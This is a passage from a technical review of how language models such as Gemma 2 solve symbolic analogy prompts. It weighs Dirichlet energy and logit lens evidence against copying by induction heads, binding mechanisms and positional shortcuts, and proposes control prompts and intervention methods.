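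If the earlier rise is genuine, the match between the energy and the answer depends partly on how the researcher reads the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the 42-layer model the energy is halfway through its fall at layer 31, the lens probability passes one half at layer 32, and the probe's passes one half at layer 25. A researcher with only the lens would conclude that the answer appears just as the categories align, but one with the probe would find it six layers earlier, which would count against the idea that the model needs the alignment to find the answer. The actual curves may lie closer together, but the order in which the probe and the energy change bears directly on the proposed mechanism, and Minegishi and colleagues report only that the two change together.

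A claim that Gemma 2 finds the counterpart at a particular layer is therefore incomplete without the method used to read the layer and the threshold. Even then, an earlier layer may have computed the answer.

### Functor application in the pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues divide analogical reasoning in their small transformer into two parts. First, the embeddings of the two categories align. Then the model applies the functor by having the functor token attend to the source entity and add its own vector to what it retrieves. They tracked the second part by measuring parallelism and the attention from functor to source, but they report neither measure for Gemma 2 or Llama. Their results from pretrained models therefore concern only the first part. In the introduction, they nevertheless conclude that the mechanism from the synthetic task is also present in pretrained models. The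 abstract's claim that the same trends appear in those models is closer to what they measured.

The attention would be harder to measure in Gemma 2. The small transformer has one layer with a single attention head (a unit that computes its own attention weights), so there is only one weight to measure. The smaller Gemma 2 model has eight heads in each of its 26 layers, which makes 208 weights from the tilde to the source entity's digit alone. In the small transformer, the functor token is also the last one before the answer, but in the Gemma 2 prompt an opening bracket and the letter e come after the tilde. The model could retrieve the source entity at the tilde or at either of these later tokens.

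The original measure of parallelism wouldn't transfer directly, because it uses the embedding and unembedding matrices. The vectors for the digits 3 and 7 in those matrices are the same whatever the prompt says, so the displacement between them can't represent a correspondence that exists only in the prompt. A version for hidden states could compare two pairs of counterparts at the same layer:

$$\cos\big(h_{e4}^{\ell} - h_{e2}^{\ell},\; h_{e7}^{\ell} - h_{e3}^{\ell}\big)$$

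A value near 1 would mean the steps from source to counterpart point in nearly the same direction. If this value rose in the layers where the energy falls, it would greatly strengthen the case for a shared functor direction. If it stayed low, counterparts would be moving closer together without forming the shifted copy that vector addition requires. The calculation needs only the hidden states that the researchers had already collected to compute the energy.

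Even a high value would only be another correlation. The researchers didn't alter any hidden states or block any attention in the pretrained models, so Gemma 2 might still answer 7 even if its counterparts never moved closer together.

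## Can the model answer the prompt without mapping relations?

A correct answer to the main prompt doesn't show that Gemma 2 compared the relations, because several simpler strategies also produce 7, and some of them don't use the relations at all.

### What the wrong answers suggest

Minegishi and colleagues list the five most likely next tokens for each of their four prompt designs. Sorting those tokens by their role in the puzzle gives some idea of what competes with the right answer in the smaller model:

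| Prompt | Correct answer | Previous answer repeated | Other unmatched entity | Rest of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 7: 0.74 | 6: 0.07 | 4: 0.08 | 5: 0.03; 2: 0.03 |
| Consecutive numbers | 6: 0.71 | 4: 0.09 | 5: 0.12 | 2 (listed twice): 0.04, 0.02 |
| Notation of the synthetic task | 7: 0.27 | 6: 0.41 | 4: 0.09 | 1: 0.08; 2: 0.05 |
| No brackets or letter e | 7: 0.09 | 6: 0.46 | 4: 0.08 | 5: 0.11; 8: 0.08 |

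The shortcut of adding 3 doesn't seem to have helped. In the main prompt, the correct answer is about nine times as likely as the other unmatched entity. With consecutive numbers, where adding 3 also gives the correct answer, it is only six times as likely. This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt of each kind.

Without the brackets and the letter e, the model puts 0.19 of its probability on 5 and 8, which appear nowhere in that prompt. The 8 may come from arithmetic, since 1 corresponds to 6, which is 5 more, and 3 plus 5 is 8. No equally simple rule gives 5, but the model may still be treating bare digits partly as numbers, which would explain why the entity markers help.

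The synthetic task's notation is a problem because the label `<r23>` joins e1 to e3, although its name suggests a relation between 2 and 3, and the labels add digits to the prompt. This version also replaces the tilde, so it's impossible to tell which change hurt performance.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues that if superficial rewording changes a model's mapping, then stable relational roles don't govern that mapping. The smaller Gemma 2 model fails by this standard. But a model could have both a relational method and a copying method, and the notation could determine which one controls the output. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have one circuit that matches surface features and another that matches relations. Their output depended on which circuit dominated at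 the position where the model made its prediction. The smaller Gemma 2 model's failures therefore leave open whether it has a relational method. If it works like these models, the failures show that its relational method is easily overridden.

### How induction heads copy

The wrong answer 6 is what a well-known copying mechanism would produce. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that work together to continue a repeated pattern. The version of the prompt without markers ends in `1~6, 3~`, and on that text the two heads would work as follows:

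1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of 6 now records that a tilde came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final tilde searches for a position that records a preceding tilde, and finds the 6.
3. The induction head copies the 6 to the final position, which raises its score as the next token.

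The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

In the main prompt, the last token is the letter e, and eleven earlier digits follow an e. Among them, 1 and 6 appear three times each, 3 twice, and 2, 4 and 7 once each. A head that matched only the last token would favour 1 or 6. If it matched the longer string `~<e`, it would find one earlier case, followed by 6. Neither match leads to 7, the correct answer, so the model must do more than copy literally when it answers correctly.

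Olsson and colleagues suggest that in large models the same heads can also match tokens that are only similar, such as the same word in two languages. They give examples of heads that do this, including in translation. They also make the broader claim that such heads account for most in-context learning, but the causal evidence for this is strong only in small models without feed-forward blocks. They describe the evidence for large models as correlational.

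A few steps of this kind could produce 7. An early head could record at the first mention of e3 that b came before it. At the second mention, another head could find the first and retrieve b. The final position could then fetch b and look for an entity that follows it. That search would find both e3 and e7, so the model would also need a way to favor e7. It apparently has one, because 3 isn't among the top five answers and so has a probability of at most 0.03.

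### Other routes to 7

At least four strategies pick e7 in the main prompt:

- **Same place:** e3 is the last entity in the first category's facts, and e7 is the last in the second's.
- **Last entity:** e7 is the last entity in the facts as a whole.
- **Same rank:** 3 is the largest number in its category, and 7 is the largest in the other.
- **Label lookup:** the letter b comes before both e3 and e7.

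The model could also narrow the choice by elimination. The prompt has already matched e6, which leaves only e4 and e7. Even a slight preference for the later one would then give the right answer.

Elimination is a bigger problem in the longer prompts, which give every correspondence but the last. Only one entity in the second category has no partner, so the model can find it without reading any of the relations. It could also get the right answer from place, recency or rank alone, or by repeating the last difference.

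Scoring by the first digit is also ambiguous in the five-entity prompt, because a 1 could be the start of the 10 in e10 or the whole number in e1, which the prompt mentions five times.

Small transformers do learn to use elimination. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model in *Beyond Induction Heads*, an earlier study from the same group, to work out which of three tasks a prompt was using from four labeled items. Partway through training, the model attended to the labels and ignored which item each one belonged to, but was still right about 75% of the time. The reason is easier to see in a simplified version with two tasks, where each item has two possible labels, one per task, and no two items share a label within a task. If one of the query's possible labels already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the query's other label must be correct.

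### Is label lookup a shortcut?

Label lookup is harder to dismiss because it uses a relation. The model would find the label that leads to e3, find the same label in the other category, and take the entity after it. This method matches entities by role rather than appearance, as Gentner's definition requires, and it satisfies the equation for the functor. In the main prompt, every relation starts from e1 or e6, so a single label fully describes the role of each other entity.

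Label lookup is a minimal kind of mapping, though. It never uses the fact that e1 corresponds to e6, and it never combines two relations, so it would fail on an entity whose role depends on a chain of relations or on several relations together. A database query can also find the row with the label b, and few people would call that an analogy. It is reasonable to conclude that label lookup counts as relational matching but doesn't show that the model represents either category as a connected structure.

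The synthetic task has the same weakness in its default setting. Each category contains 10 entities and therefore 90 directed relations, whose labels come at random from a set of 10,000. No entity has the same label on two of its outgoing relations, which leaves 3,645 pairs of relations that could share a label, each with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The expected number of repeats is

$$\frac{3645}{10000} \approx 0.36$$

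so in most runs every label identifies one pair of entities in each category. With only 100 labels the expected number rises to about 36, and at that setting the small transformer never learns the analogy. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that diverse relations are essential for telling entities apart. The result also fits a model that relies on individual labels and fails when they become ambiguous.

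### How models retrieve an entity from the prompt

To use any relation in the prompt, a model has to keep track of which entities belong together. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model gives each person and the matching country a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. For an attribute a (here a country) in the k-th pair, the hidden state is roughly a sum:

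$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term represents the country and the second represents the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country with Bob's tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B by exchanging the two countries' tags while leaving the rest of the vectors unchanged. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second. When they also exchanged the people's tags, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect. The model therefore used the tags, and its answers depended on whether they matched. Feng and Steinhardt also found a bias relevant to e7. Moving an attribute to a later position made the model more likely to choose it, whoever it belonged to.

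Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models retrieve entities in three ways at once, and they tested the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma 2 model among others. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt rearranges the pairs so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the last token's hidden state from the second prompt into the model's run on the first, and each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

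- A **positional** mechanism carries over "the second pair" and gives jam.
- A **lexical** mechanism carries over "Ann" and gives ale.
- A **reflexive** mechanism carries over a pointer to the answer itself and gives pie.

If the copied state has no effect, the answer is still tea.

In Gemma 2, the last token position gathered this information in layers 16 to 18. In lists of 20 groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position for the first and last groups, but position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. The analogy prompt has four facts, and the answer is in the last one, where retrieval by position is strongest.

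The balance depends on the model's architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that encode position the same way at every layer, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A content-based mechanism had the largest share in the nine models that vary the encoding across layers, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Newer models might therefore solve the same analogy prompt with a different mechanism, even if their energy and logit lens curves look like Gemma 2's.

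In these studies, the model has to supply one half of a stated pair. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) use a task closer to an analogy in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Their texts give several facts about each person, for example that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", and the answer is Berlin. They chose this form partly because a direct question would let the model use induction heads to copy from matching text.

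In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the researchers found a small set of directions along which the answers form a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the relation. They propose that the model reads the relation from Perm and the person from Jose, then retrieves the answer in that cell. When they shifted the relation coordinate at Perm, the original answer's score fell and the score of the next cell's answer rose. Disturbing the grid directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

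The relation axis could represent only the order of the facts. To check, the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people but not the first. A grid fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the coordinates in the original texts well, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect). Relations with similar meanings also had similar representations. Both results suggest that the model looks up facts by relation rather than by their position in the text, at least for English sentences in this model.

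The main analogy prompt would fit such a grid. The stated match between e1 and e6 identifies the row for e6, the first mention of e3 supplies the column for b, and the cell where they meet contains e7. That would be a relational solution, and a person would solve the puzzle by hand the same way. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models represent relational structure separately from the identity of the entities, based on experiments that perturbed hidden states. But nobody has shown that Gemma 2 uses a grid for the symbol prompt, and the model's strong reliance on position makes the simpler methods plausible.

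### Prompts that would separate the strategies

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' design works because each mechanism predicts a different answer. The same idea can be applied to the analogy prompt without touching the hidden states. Five variants would do most of the work:

```
Reversed facts:  <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>b<e7>, <e6>a<e4>.
                 <e1>~<e6>, <e3>~<e

Renumbered:      <e4>a<e5>, <e4>b<e1>. <e9>a<e2>, <e9>b<e8>.
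                 <e4>~<e9>, <e1>~<e

Earlier entity:  <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>a<e4>, <e6>b<e7>.
                 <e1>~<e6>, <e2>~<e

Shared label:    <e1>a<e2>, <e2>a<e3>. <e6>a<e4>, <e7>a<e6>.
                 <e1>~<e7>, <e3>~<e

Third category:  <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>a<e4>, <e6>b<e7>.
                 <e9>a<e8>, <e9>b<e5>. <e1>~<e6>, <e3>~<e
```

Each would be a single line in practice. The strategies predict these answers:

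| Strategy | Main | Reversed facts | Renumbered | Earlier entity | Shared label | Third category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the relations from the given partner | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Label lookup | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 or 6 | 7 or 5 |
| Same place in the facts | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 or 5 |
| Last entity in the facts | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Same rank by number | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 or 9 |
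| Repeat the previous answer | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Add the previous difference | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Reversing the facts is the simplest test. If the model switches from 7 to 4, it was relying on position or recency. If it stays with 7, it may still be looking up the label, which only the last two variants test. In the shared-label prompt, e3 is two steps from e1, and both steps have the label a. The model has to take two steps from e7 to reach e4, because the label alone can't distinguish e4 from e6. In the third-category prompt, b leads to both e7 and e5, and only the stated match between e1 and e6 makes e7 correct.

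Gemma 2 probably mixes strategies, so the probabilities of the wrong answers would matter as much as the top answer. A fall from 0.74 to 0.50 on the reversed prompt would mean little if the lost probability were spread over many digits, but a lot if it all went to 4. Each variant would also need many sets of digits to average out any bias the model has toward particular numbers.

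## Can the energy fall for reasons other than analogy?

A falling Dirichlet energy shows only that certain hidden states have moved closer together. Copying, local context or a change in vector length could cause the fall without any analogy. The clearest example is in the study from which Minegishi and colleagues took their measure. Its task contains no analogy, yet the energy falls before the model's answers improve, and later experiments suggest that the model gets most of those answers by copying.

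### Random walks on a grid of words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They started at one word, repeatedly moved to a random neighbouring word, and listed each word they reached. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. The researchers also used a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30. Because the arrangement was random, the model could learn it only from the prompt, as in the analogy task.

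Each word's vector was the average of the hidden states at its occurrences within the last 50 tokens. Early layers still reflected ordinary meaning. In the ring task, "apple" and "orange" lay close together at layer 6, but by about layer 26 of 32 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring. A two-dimensional plot can miss this kind of change. When the researchers arranged the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order, the normal weekly cycle still filled the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Digits have a familiar order too, so the plots of Gemma 2 could have the same problem.

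Park and colleagues computed the energy over pairs of words that were neighbours on the graph, and tracked it as the prompt grew longer. They measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, and they found the same order in both Gemma 2 models. They concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task, and suggested that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement. This hypothesis is about a growing prompt, whereas Minegishi and colleagues follow one short prompt through successive layers, so the earlier result supports theirs only indirectly.

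Park and colleagues also warn that the energy has a trivial minimum. It would be zero if every word had the same vector, but the vectors would then contain no information about the grid. They argue that this didn't happen, because the words stayed apart in the plots, accuracy was high and the energy never reached zero. They also standardised the vectors (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), which rules out the trivial solution, and got similar but noisier results.

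Finally, they ran a small causal test on 1,000 random prompts. They changed the last word's hidden state so that its first two or three principal components matched those of a different word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened 57% of the time with two components and 68% with three, compared with 17% when they changed nothing and 16% when they used a random vector. The components clearly affect the prediction, but the test doesn't show that the model uses a map of the grid. Giving a hidden state the coordinates of "bird" may make later layers process it as "bird", and they could then copy whatever followed "bird" earlier in the prompt.

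### Copying can produce the same geometry

The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) argues for copying as an explanation. Each step in a random walk goes to a neighbour, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. Induction heads can supply that answer without any information about the grid.

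The post tests this on the same Llama model and the four-by-four grid, with prompts of 1,400 tokens. It ranks the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behave like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random text. It then ablates the top ones, which means setting their output to zero. The accuracies are averages over 16 walks:

| Heads ablated | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
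| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Ablating the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the hidden states at layer 26 still formed a grid. So the grid isn't enough to produce the right answers. Ablating the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because induction heads depend on what previous-token heads copy, so accuracy would fall whether or not the model used the grid.

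The post also explains where the grid could come from. In a random walk, the preceding word that a previous-token head copies from is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours. To test the idea without a language model, the post assigns each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and mixes once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

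Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i. A PCA plot of the random vectors shows no structure, but after this single step it shows a clear grid.

If the vectors start at right angles to each other with length 1, every squared distance is 2. In a large grid where each word has four neighbours, the mixing step lowers the squared distance between neighbours to 1.5 and raises it to 2.5 between words far apart. Mixing alone therefore lowers the energy by a quarter, without any prediction being made or task being solved.

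Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model could name any word it had already seen once, or twice, and neither curve matched Llama's. But they assumed perfect recall after one or two sightings, so their result doesn't rule out attention heads that copy more reliably as examples accumulate.

The ICLR blog post acknowledges two gaps in its account. Real attention heads transform the vectors they copy, while the simulation adds them unchanged. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. For a fuller explanation, the post cites *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025). Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The paper proves that if attention repeatedly averages over words chosen according to the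 current word, the hidden states settle into a smooth arrangement and the energy falls without reaching zero, both as the prompt grows and from layer to layer.

That theory predicts a fall with depth, like the one Minegishi and colleagues plot, but it doesn't apply directly here. The proof takes the attention pattern as given, leaves out residual connections, and assumes a text more than ten times as long as its vocabulary. The analogy prompt has about 60 tokens, drawn from about 14 distinct ones.

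*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, is the nearest thing to a reply. The researchers gave models random walks that mixed two competing graphs. The hidden states represented both graphs at once, in separate directions, which the researchers consider hard to explain by copying alone. Replacing late-layer hidden states with ones from another prompt transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs also moved predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors did not. They conclude that models infer structure and copy in parallel.

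This is a plausible compromise, but some of the evidence also fits the simpler account. If a prompt contains steps from two graphs, previous-token heads will mix in neighbours from both. A late hidden state already contains most of the prediction, so changing it should change the model's preference, however the model computed that preference.

### Structure that a model fails to use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tests whether models can use the geometry once it has formed. The paper calls a representation inert if an observer can decode it but it has no causal role in the model's response. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B were given random walks on grids, or random pairs of neighbours when the words were arranged in a line. The hidden states generally came to reflect the layout.

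In the first experiment, they changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give a valid next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. Over 1,000 random assignments of words to positions, the models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but often failed to in the second. The energy was about the same in both, and if anything slightly better in the second. Copying would explain the difference in accuracy well. An induction head can look up the walk's last word while the model is processing that word, but the formatting tokens that follow have no matching step in the walk.

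The second experiment comes closer to analogy. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it on the grid, followed by a new word to apply the rule to. The models were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, picking at random among the words seen next to the given word would score 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Longer walks didn't help. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

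Because "two steps down" is a fixed displacement, a model whose hidden states mirror the grid could apply the rule by adding the same vector to every word, which is how Minegishi and colleagues think a model applies a functor. The models had roughly the right geometry but mostly failed to use it this way. One reason may be that the words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. Gemma 2 answers the analogy prompt correctly, so it has some working method, but these results are a reason to doubt that low energy between counterparts is part of that method.

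### What surrounds each entity in the analogy prompt

The analogy prompt isn't a random walk, but its layout also gives counterparts something in common besides their roles. In the facts, the tokens on either side of each entity are:

| Entity | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| e2 | a | comma |
| e4 | a | comma |
| e3 | b | full stop |
| e7 | b | full stop |
| e1 (two mentions) | start of text; comma | a; b |
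| e6 (two mentions) | full stop; comma | a; b |

Consider first the label. A previous-token head would add information about b to the opening brackets of both e3 and e7. On the grid, mixing lowered the energy because each word absorbed part of the word it was being compared with. Here both counterparts absorb the same third vector, which cancels out:

$$\lVert (h_{e3}+u_b)-(h_{e7}+u_b)\rVert^2=\lVert h_{e3}-h_{e7}\rVert^2$$

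Adding the same label vector to both counterparts leaves the raw energy unchanged, while mismatched pairs such as e3 and e4 move apart because their labels differ. If all the entity and label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared distance after addition is 2 for counterparts and 4 for mismatched pairs that follow different labels. Rescaling the mixed vectors to length 1 halves these to 1 and 2. Adding shared labels therefore can't on its own explain a fall in raw energy, but it could make counterparts look aligned in a PCA plot or in any normalised measure.

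Some counterparts are also next to each other in the prompt, so the mixing seen on the grid applies to them directly. In `<e1>~<e6>`, attention could add part of e1 to e6. If it added half of e1's vector, the squared distance between them would fall from 2 to 1.25. Only one of the three pairs is adjacent in the main prompt, but the longer prompts state every correspondence except the last. If Minegishi and colleagues included these mentions in their averages, listing the counterparts next to each other would have been enough to bring most of them together.

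Induction heads could also affect the other two pairs in the main prompt. At the letter e inside `<e7>`, the model hasn't yet processed the 7. The string `b<e` has occurred once before, followed by 3, so a head that matches the whole string would predict 3. Inside `<e4>`, it would predict 2, because 2 followed `a<e`. Both predictions are wrong, but each predicted digit belongs to the entity's counterpart. Since each entity's vector is an average over all four of its tokens, the wrong prediction becomes part of the vector for e7 and may bring it closer to e3. If so, copying alone would lower the raw energy of the correct pairs. Applying the logit lens at the letter e inside `<e7>` would show whether the model makes this prediction, and at which layers.

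In the final layers, hidden states can also become more alike because they lead to similar next-token predictions. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp transition from layers that process the context to layers that form the prediction, after which the angles between hidden states gradually come to reflect how similar their next-token predictions are. In the analogy prompt, the letter e follows every opening bracket and a closing bracket follows every digit, so late hidden states at those two positions should become more alike for all six entities, whether or not they correspond. At the closing bracket, the similarity would be greater for the corresponding pairs, since a comma follows both e2 and e4 and a full stop follows both e3 and e7.

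### Changes in vector length

The same paper found that the lengths of hidden states vary in ways largely unrelated to how similar the predictions are. The energy combines length and angle. For two vectors of equal length r at an angle θ,

$$\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 = 2r^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

Length can therefore change the energy by itself or hide a real alignment. Suppose the cosine between counterparts rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over several layers while the vectors grow from length 1 to 1.6. The squared distance goes from 1 to 1.02, so the energy looks flat even though the directions converge. If growth then slows in the later layers, the energy will start to fall long after the alignment began. A plot of the energy without the lengths therefore doesn't reliably show when alignment begins. Minegishi and colleagues discuss how growing vectors affect the energy during training, but not across the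 layers of Gemma 2.

### Controls for each explanation

The comparison with mismatched pairs that the published energy lacks can be written as a ratio:

$$R^{\ell}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance over the 3 counterpart pairs}}{\text{mean squared distance over the 6 mismatched pairs}}$$

An R of 1 would mean that counterparts are no closer than other pairs. R doesn't change if every vector is doubled, or if all six entities move evenly towards a common point, a milder version of the trivial solution. Scaling each vector to length 1 before computing R would also remove differences in length between entities.

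Subtracting each category's average vector before computing R would make it relevant to vector addition. If one category is an exact shifted copy of the other, R would then be exactly 0, no matter how far apart the categories are. In the earlier two-dimensional example, R would be 0 for arrangement one, where adding a fixed vector works, and about 0.35 for arrangement two, where it doesn't, even though arrangement two has a much lower raw energy.

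R can't separate an analogy from shared surroundings, because these also favour the correct pairs. That requires different prompts. Two simple ones change only the labels in the second category:

```
Original:        <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>a<e4>, <e6>b<e7>.
Labels swapped:  <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>b<e4>, <e6>a<e7>.
New labels:      <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>. <e6>c<e4>, <e6>d<e7>.
```

Swapping the labels makes e4 the counterpart of e3 without changing any entity's position or punctuation. If e3 still ends up closer to e7, the layout is the cause. With new labels, the relations no longer determine whether e3 corresponds to e4 or e7. If the energy between e3 and e7 still falls by the same amount, the shared relations contributed nothing to the fall.

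The choice of mention also matters. Later text can't affect earlier hidden states, so curves based only on the mentions in the facts would look the same if the prompt never asked for an analogy. Measuring each mention separately would show whether the energy falls in the facts, at the question, or in both.

| Possible cause of the fall | Control | Result if that cause is responsible |
|---|---|---|
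| All vectors shrink, or all entities converge | Compute R | R stays the same while the energy falls |
| The model guesses the counterpart's digit too early | Use only the hidden states at the digit | The fall weakens or disappears |
| Counterparts stand side by side | Measure each mention separately | The fall is limited to mentions after the tilde |
| Counterparts share a place and punctuation | Swap the labels in the second category | e3 stays closer to e7 than to e4 |
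| Counterparts share a label | Add a third category with the same labels | e3 is as close to the third category's entity as to e7 |

The last control can use the third-category prompt from the previous section, where both e7 and e5 follow b and precede a full stop. The researcher has to measure e3 at its second mention, which comes after the stated match between e1 and e6, and should alternate the order of the second and third categories so that recency doesn't favour either. If e3 moved closer to e7 than to e5 there, neither the label nor the punctuation could explain it.

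## Where do interventions place the computation?

Minegishi and colleagues only read Gemma 2's hidden states, so their results can't show which layers the model relies on. An intervention can test this by altering one step of the computation and letting the rest run as usual. If the answer changes, the altered step affected it. The causal evidence so far comes from studies of related tasks.

Most of these studies use attention knockout or activation patching. Attention knockout stops one token position from reading another. Normally position i gives each position j up to and including itself a weight

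$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where s_ij is a score that the attention head computes. Knockout sets s_ij to minus infinity in chosen layers. The weight on j becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the answer depends on something that position i reads from position j in those layers, the answer should get worse.

In activation patching, the researcher copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the answer shifts in the expected direction.

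How precisely an intervention identifies a layer depends on what the researcher copies. Suppose layer 12 writes the role of e3 into the hidden state at e3, and layer 18 is the last layer in which another position reads it. The residual stream keeps what layer 12 wrote, so copying the whole hidden state at e3 after any layer from 12 to 17 changes the answer. That range shows how long the answer depends on the information at e3. Copying just what one layer's attention adds to the stream would change the answer only at layer 12.

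### What an intervention can miss

A model may have a backup head for the same step. If one head fetches the digit 7 in layer 15 and another can fetch it in layer 19, blocking only one of them doesn't change the answer. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither layer matters.

Blocking several neighbouring layers at once disables more of the components that could compensate for a blocked layer, but it locates the computation less precisely. If only layer 15 matters and each test blocks eight consecutive layers, accuracy drops in all eight tests that include layer 15.

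An intervention can also break the model in ways unrelated to the task. Setting a head's output to zero, or moving a hidden state from layer 20 to layer 3, gives later layers vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Patching in activations from a similar prompt reduces this problem. A control edit of the same size elsewhere in the model shows how much of the effect is general damage.

A successful patch shows that information passed through the patched location, but the model may have computed it earlier. For example, copying the last position's hidden state after the last layer always transfers the answer, because that state already determines the prediction.

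### Blocking and repairing word analogies

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, applied both methods to prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the correct answer is "George Orwell". They tested Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-7B, the predecessor of Gemma 2.

Unlike the symbol prompt, these analogies depend on stored knowledge, so a wrong answer could just mean that the model doesn't know who wrote *1984*. The researchers generated 50,000 analogies from a knowledge base and kept one only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They also removed analogies that the model could answer without making the comparison, which they tested by deleting "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair and checking whether the model still produced "George Orwell".

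Between 1,733 and 2,600 analogies remained, depending on the model, and the researchers sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases for each. The filters make the failures informative because the model has the facts it needs and still gets the analogy wrong. But only 3% to 5% of the original analogies passed the filters, so the results may not apply to ordinary analogies.

In the knockout experiment, the researchers stopped the last token, "to", from attending to one earlier part of the prompt at a time. They blocked a window equal to a fifth of the model's layers, which is eight layers in Llama-2-13B. They mainly report Qwen2.5-14B, whose behaviour they consider representative:

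- Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference.
- Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the mid-upper layers clearly lowered accuracy, and the effect of "Jane Austen" came slightly earlier.
- In the cases that the model got wrong, blocking the word "as" in early to middle layers often changed its output.

The model may still use "Persuasion" despite the first result, because knockout cuts only the direct path from that title to the last token. "Jane Austen" comes later in the text, so its position can attend to "Persuasion", and all the necessary information about the first pair may reach the last token from there. This would also explain why "Jane Austen" matters so much.

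Lee and colleagues examined what these positions contain using Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. They could recover facts about the entities equally well in correct and incorrect cases, but the relation, such as "author of", much less often in incorrect ones. They conclude that missing relational information explains many failures.

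The decoding prompts weaken this conclusion. To decode the hidden state of "Jane Austen", the researchers gave the model three examples of pairs with their relations, then "Persuasion is to" followed by the inserted state. The model could identify Austen from that state and infer "author of" during decoding, even if the state contained nothing about authorship. For "1984", the decoding prompt included the answer, George Orwell. The gap between correct and incorrect cases might therefore partly reflect which relations are hard for the model to name.

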